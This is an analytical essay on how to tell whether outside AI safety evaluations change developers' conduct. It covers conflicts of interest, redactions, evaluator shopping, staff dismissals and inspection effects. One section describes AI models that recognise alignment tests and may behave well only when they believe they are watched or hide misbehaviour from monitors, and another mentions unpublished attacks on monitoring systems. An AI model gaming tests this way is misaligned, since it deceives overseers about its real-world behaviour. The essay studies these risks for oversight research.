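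Forecasting questions about launch dates can also reveal a company's plans, and they could move share prices once the developer is publicly traded, as Anthropic is preparing to be. The forecasts should therefore stay sealed until after the release, which rules out public prediction markets for anything based on inside knowledge.

Insiders may also distort their answers. An insider who wants the company to look responsible without outside help can claim before the evaluation that a safeguard was already very likely, and scoring can reward this. Suppose an insider privately gives the safeguard a 0.3 chance but reports 0.8. The evaluator then finds a flaw, and the developer adds the safeguard because of it. The false forecast scores 0.04, which is better than the 0.49 the honest one would have scored. If the forecast after the findings is 0.9, the evaluation's apparent effect also shrinks from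 0.6 to 0.1.

The remedy is to ask for two forecasts at the start, one assuming the evaluator reports a serious flaw and one assuming it doesn't, and to score only the one whose condition comes true. If most reports are clean, an insider who exaggerates the second forecast will usually get a worse score. When the evaluator does report a flaw, the second forecast becomes an estimate of Y(0), the outcome without the finding. Nobody can score that estimate, so it is only as credible as the same people's record on clean reports.

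### Why a shift in forecasts isn't proof

A change in forecasts measures how much influence people expect the findings to have. If forecasters raise the probability of a safeguard from 0.2 to 0.7 and the developer then ignores the report, the forecasts have moved by 0.5 even though the evaluation did not affect the developer's decision.

The size of the shift also depends on who is forecasting. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared alongside an assessment that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reported that many people changed their expectations a lot after reading the assessment, and that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Having already expected something similar,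 thezvi barely changed expectations. A study of forecasters like thezvi would have suggested that the assessment contained little news.

On the day METR published that assessment, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon report where it stood against its own safety framework and announce new safety measures. Anthropic had seen METR's findings before publication, so the promise could have been a response to them or part of an existing plan. Forecasts collected from staff before METR began could have helped show which it was, and dated drafts of the plan still could.

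Forecasts and documents are most useful together. Suppose forecasters gave a safeguard a 0.2 chance without the finding and 0.7 with it, and the developer then added it. If the finding could only have made the safeguard more likely, the probability that it made the difference is (0.7 − 0.2) ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.71. This can replace a guessed prior. Forecasters inside the developer already know whether the safeguard was in the plans, so its absence from them shouldn't be counted again as evidence. The citation in the minutes is still new evidence. By the earlier figures, it is 3.75 times as likely if the review was the cause as if it wasn't, so it raises the probability from 0.71 to about 0.90.

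## Detecting cosmetic and harmful effects

An evaluator's finding may lead to a change that exists only on paper or leaves people less safe, even when records and forecasts both indicate that the finding had an effect. Researchers will miss both problems if they look only for improvements. For example, a developer might rewrite a risk report without changing its safeguards, or cut its own testing because outsiders now do some of it.

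### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator that needs a developer's money, access or goodwill has a reason to soften its reports. It can do this without lying, by giving the developer the benefit of the doubt on close calls or by choosing a less awkward subject for its next evaluation. The factories in Gujarat paid their own auditors, who did much worse.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises the most obvious concern, a potential conflict of interest. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly for now, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture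 also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

Even if Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's money, the people who run the account could depend on it far more than the firm does. If Anthropic spent its $1 billion evenly over five years and all of it went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, only about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue, and Andersen still failed to stop the fraud. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work at Anthropic, is much smaller than its parent, so it may depend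 more on the account.

METR takes no payment from developers, but it has disclosed personal ties. It works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. During its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

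Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, gave NPR the usual reply that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Both could be right, since a small field may have no expert evaluators who are unconnected.

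METR's published reports don't look especially lenient. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News. But nobody knows what a less connected evaluator would have written. To find out, researchers could give a second team the same access and see whether it reports more severe flaws.

### Choosing a lenient evaluator

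Honest evaluators can still produce biased results if the developer chooses among them. Suppose five evaluators would give the same safeguards an average score of 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 between them. A developer that picks one at random can expect a score of 60. One that knows which evaluator will score it highest can expect about 72, because the highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the developer's guesses have a correlation of only 0.5 with the actual scores, it can still expect about 66.

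Financial auditing offers some evidence that companies shop for favourable opinions. Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite decision about whether to change auditors. This suggests that their decisions helped them avoid unfavourable reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their evaluators, but Anthropic's treatment of METR is evidence that it does not shop for favorable reviews. In May, METR wrote that one of Anthropic's reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and by October METR had more access than any of Anthropic's other evaluators.

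Researchers can look for developers that change evaluators after a bad report and then get a better report. Regression to the mean would produce some of that improvement anyway, so researchers should compare these developers with others that received equally bad reports and kept the same evaluator.

### Control over what gets published

Developers have had some control over most of what METR has published about their non-public work, though the terms vary.

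| METR's work | The developer's control | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Redactions before publication | Cuts to a checklist of developer assurances, long extracts of the model's reasoning and some background, none of which affected the conclusions |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, 2025 | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post | METR had not verified OpenAI's assurances |
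| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Four companies approved which non-public evidence METR could use | No important redactions beyond those noted in the report |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The first row comes from a comment by Sato on LessWrong, and the second from METR's own note on independence. For the third, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the redactions. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a reposted thread, adds that each company got a private report and had no editorial control over the public one.

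In the November case, METR could freely share the highest-level conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, according to thezvi. Anthropic withheld evidence including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't check METR's judgement that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

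Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement published by ETV Bharat, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made the opposing case in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra argued that the science of these risks is too immature for the public to rely on evaluators' private judgement. If nobody agrees on how to measure a risk, other researchers need the evidence to work out better methods.

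Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared quotations from the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed "plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public learned of the difference because an outsider had read both versions, which is a benefit of assurance, but the disclosure came about three months late.

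Heavy redaction doesn't by itself show that a developer is hiding bad news. Evaluators with deeper access see more confidential material, so their reports will need more redactions. It would be more worrying if a developer redacted 80% of the unfavourable findings and 40% of the favourable ones, though even this could have an innocent explanation. At Anthropic, the evidence that best explains a dangerous acceleration is also the most useful to a competitor, so a company might redact the same pages whether it was protecting trade secrets or its image.

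Some findings never reach the public in any form. METR's March test of Anthropic's monitoring produced a 26-page report, according to 4o4-ai. Anthropic received all of it, while only some METR staff received even a redacted version. Publishing working attacks on a monitoring system would be reckless, but the number and severity of the flaws would usually be safe to disclose.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

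Evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. On 8 October 2026, safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang publicly disputed OpenAI's reasons for dismissing them the week before. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Their accounts differ in detail. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without specifics, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing intellectual property. Wang wrote that the stated reason was access to an executive's email. She said she had needed that access for work and couldn't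 get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator (carried by KJZZ as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said an investigation had found a more serious breach of trust than the researchers' letter described, and that it was still committed to embedding assessors. METR declined to comment.

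The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but that hasn't happened, and OpenAI announced an agreement with METR five weeks later. They also feared that colleagues would become afraid to talk to evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because those colleagues can't see the evidence either.

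If employees became less willing to talk to evaluators, a developer would look safer. Suppose 30% of an evaluator's findings begin with a tip from an employee, and half of those employees stop talking. The evaluator then finds 15% fewer problems, although nothing has been fixed. Researchers could track how many employees accept requests for interviews and how many findings begin with employees' tips. Someone other than the developer could also survey staff anonymously about whether they feel free to speak.

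### Good behaviour while inspectors are present

The best evidence that people behave differently during an inspection comes from American hospitals. Accreditation inspectors arrive unannounced and usually stay for less than a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme, who were admitted to 1,984 hospitals in the week of a visit with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

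In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in other weeks. After adjustment for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% interval 0.01 to 0.22). Across the 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks, that gap amounts to about 290 fewer deaths (95% interval about 25 to 540). When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, the actual fall was larger than the fall in 99.5% of the shuffles. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points.

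The improvement disappeared after the inspectors left. If inspectors visit for one week every three years and the effect lasts only that week, the average reduction over the three years is 0.12 ÷ 156, or less than 0.001 percentage points. A researcher who measured only the inspection week would overstate the average benefit by a factor of about 156.

But accreditation may achieve more than this calculation suggests. Hospitals might keep higher standards all year because inspectors could come at any time. The study would miss that benefit because every hospital in it was subject to the same inspections. The researchers also didn't find out what staff did differently. Lengths of stay and measured safety problems such as hospital-acquired infections didn't change detectably.

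No comparable data exist for AI developers. Researchers could use system logs to collect them, for example by recording the share of internal agents' activity that a developer monitors each week. If that share were 70% before an evaluators' visit, 95% during it and 72% afterwards, most of the gain would be temporary. Having evaluators on site permanently would leave fewer weeks unobserved, but a developer could still behave better in projects the evaluators can see than in those they can't.

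### Models that recognise a test

AI models may also behave well only when they think they are being watched. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, writing in METR's *Notes*, had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. This ability gives models the opportunity to behave differently when their alignment is being tested, but the study doesn't show that they do.

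A model's test results can improve because it has become better at detecting tests, even if its behaviour in real use has not changed. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, never misbehaves when it detects a test, and detects half of all tests. Evaluators will observe a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%. If they report this and the developer retrains the model, the new version may detect 90% of tests, which lowers the observed rate to 0.1%. Researchers comparing the two rates would credit the evaluators with an 80% reduction, even though users still face misbehaviour in 1% of tasks.

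Researchers who work on these tests disagree about how bad the problem already is. Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in settings where they think nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current AIs don't game their tasks to pursue long-term goals. Mallen's point is about motives, so models could still behave better in tests for other reasons, such as having learned in training what graders reward.

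A growing gap between test results and misbehaviour in monitored real use would be the clearest warning. Evaluators can reduce the problem by building tests from records of real tasks and by monitoring real use directly, though monitoring would fail if a model hid its misbehaviour.

### Better scores without better outcomes

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were a favourite example of published inspection results making people safer. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

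In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) expanded the hospital data and improved the method, but could not reproduce the fall in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California shortly before grading began. They ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

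In an invented example, an outbreak raises illness in Los Angeles from 100 cases to 125. When it ends, cases return to 100, a fall of 20%. Illness in the rest of the state stays flat, so the grades seem to have caused the fall. But cases in San Diego, which had the same outbreak, also fall by 20%, so comparing Los Angeles with San Diego gives an effect of zero.

The newer study doesn't show that grading is useless, and restaurants may well have become cleaner. But higher inspection scores alone can't establish that they did, because inspectors may also become more generous once the score determines a letter grade. A study of AI assurance has the same weakness if it mainly measures how well developers do on the evaluators' own checklist. It should also measure something the checklist doesn't directly reward, such as how long a new team of experts takes to break a safeguard.

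### Less internal safety work

Apollo worried early on that developers would rely on auditors and do less themselves. In the earlier example, internal testing caught 60% of serious flaws, outside testing caught 50%, and together they caught 80%. If the developer cuts its own testing so that it catches only 40%, the combined figure falls to 1 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 70%, and half the benefit of outside testing is lost. If internal testing catches only 20%, the combined figure is 60%, the same as before outside testing began. The evaluators would still catch half of all flaws and could truthfully report that they were finding more and more flaws the developer had missed.

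Outside reviews can also take time from the people best placed to do the internal work. For the November assessment, METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring how much AI contributes to its own development. They met METR frequently and spent substantial time collecting and analysing data. That may have been an excellent use of their time, but a study should count any time taken from internal work as a downside of the review.

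There is no public evidence that any frontier developer has cut safety work because of outside evaluators. Anthropic says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The November assessment might have produced relevant data, because METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

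Researchers should ask for the number of internal safety staff, their hours and their computing budget, starting before the outside evaluators arrive. A fall in staff isn't conclusive, since AI tools may let fewer people do the same work. A fall would be more worrying if the internal team also began finding fewer flaws in models of similar quality.

### Faster or wider release

A favourable report can give a developer the confidence to release a model sooner or to more people. If outside review leads to fixes that cut the expected harm per user by 20%, but the developer then opens the model to 50% more users, total expected harm rises by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). The benefits also reach 50% more people, so this is a bad outcome only if the harm from the extra users outweighs the benefits to them. The developer may misjudge that balance if the report made the model look safer than it is.

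According to Reuters, AI companies have pitched external evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing it down, while Amodei presents them as a way to verify that companies have slowed down. No developer has said that a favourable outside report led it to bring a release forward.

The risk is greatest when the report depends on the developer's word. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development along existing trends would pose low risk for six months. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, including one that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It acknowledged that it had not verified these assurances and was assuming they were true. Such assurances can be wrong, as Anthropic's first answer to a similar question in 2025 had needed correcting.

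To test whether favourable assurance reports make developers overconfident, researchers could record how long developers take to release a model after favourable and unfavourable reports. Safer models can reasonably be released sooner, so a shorter wait after a favourable report is not enough to show overconfidence. But if models released quickly after favourable reports later turn out to have more serious flaws than models released slowly after equally favourable reports, the developers who released quickly were probably overconfident.

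### Checks to build into a study

Five checks would catch most of these effects, though each can give a false alarm.

| Check | Worrying result | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced reviews | Safeguards are weaker than in announced reviews | Staff had no time to gather the right records |
| Repeat testing by a second evaluator | It finds serious flaws in systems the first one cleared | It had more time, better access or newer attacks |
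| Outcomes outside the audited area | They get worse as audited safeguards improve | New threats appeared in the unaudited area |
| Internal safety staffing | Staff numbers and internal findings both fall | There were fewer flaws left to find |
| A count of unpublished findings | Most serious findings stay secret | Publishing them would help attackers |

Evaluators who work at the company all year can still carry out unannounced reviews. They could pick one week in four at random, after it has ended, and examine that week's logs. The developer would know that checks were happening but not which weeks to prepare for.

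The second evaluator should retest a random sample of what the first one cleared, as the engineers did in Gujarat. Small samples give limited reassurance. If the second evaluator retests 30 safeguards and finds no serious flaws, up to about 10% of the cleared safeguards could still have them. The second evaluator should also retest fixes. METR and Redwood found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affect its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

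The number of unpublished findings is the easiest of the five to report, and it can greatly change a study's results. If an evaluator publishes 10 findings and the developer has fixed 9, the uptake rate appears to be 90%. If the evaluator then discloses that another 15 findings remain confidential, the true rate could be anywhere from 36% (9 of 25) to 96% (24 of 25). Publishing how many of the 15 the developer has fixed would give the exact rate without revealing any flaws. Evaluators should secure the right to publish both the number of confidential findings and the number fixed in the contract, before either side knows what those numbers will be.
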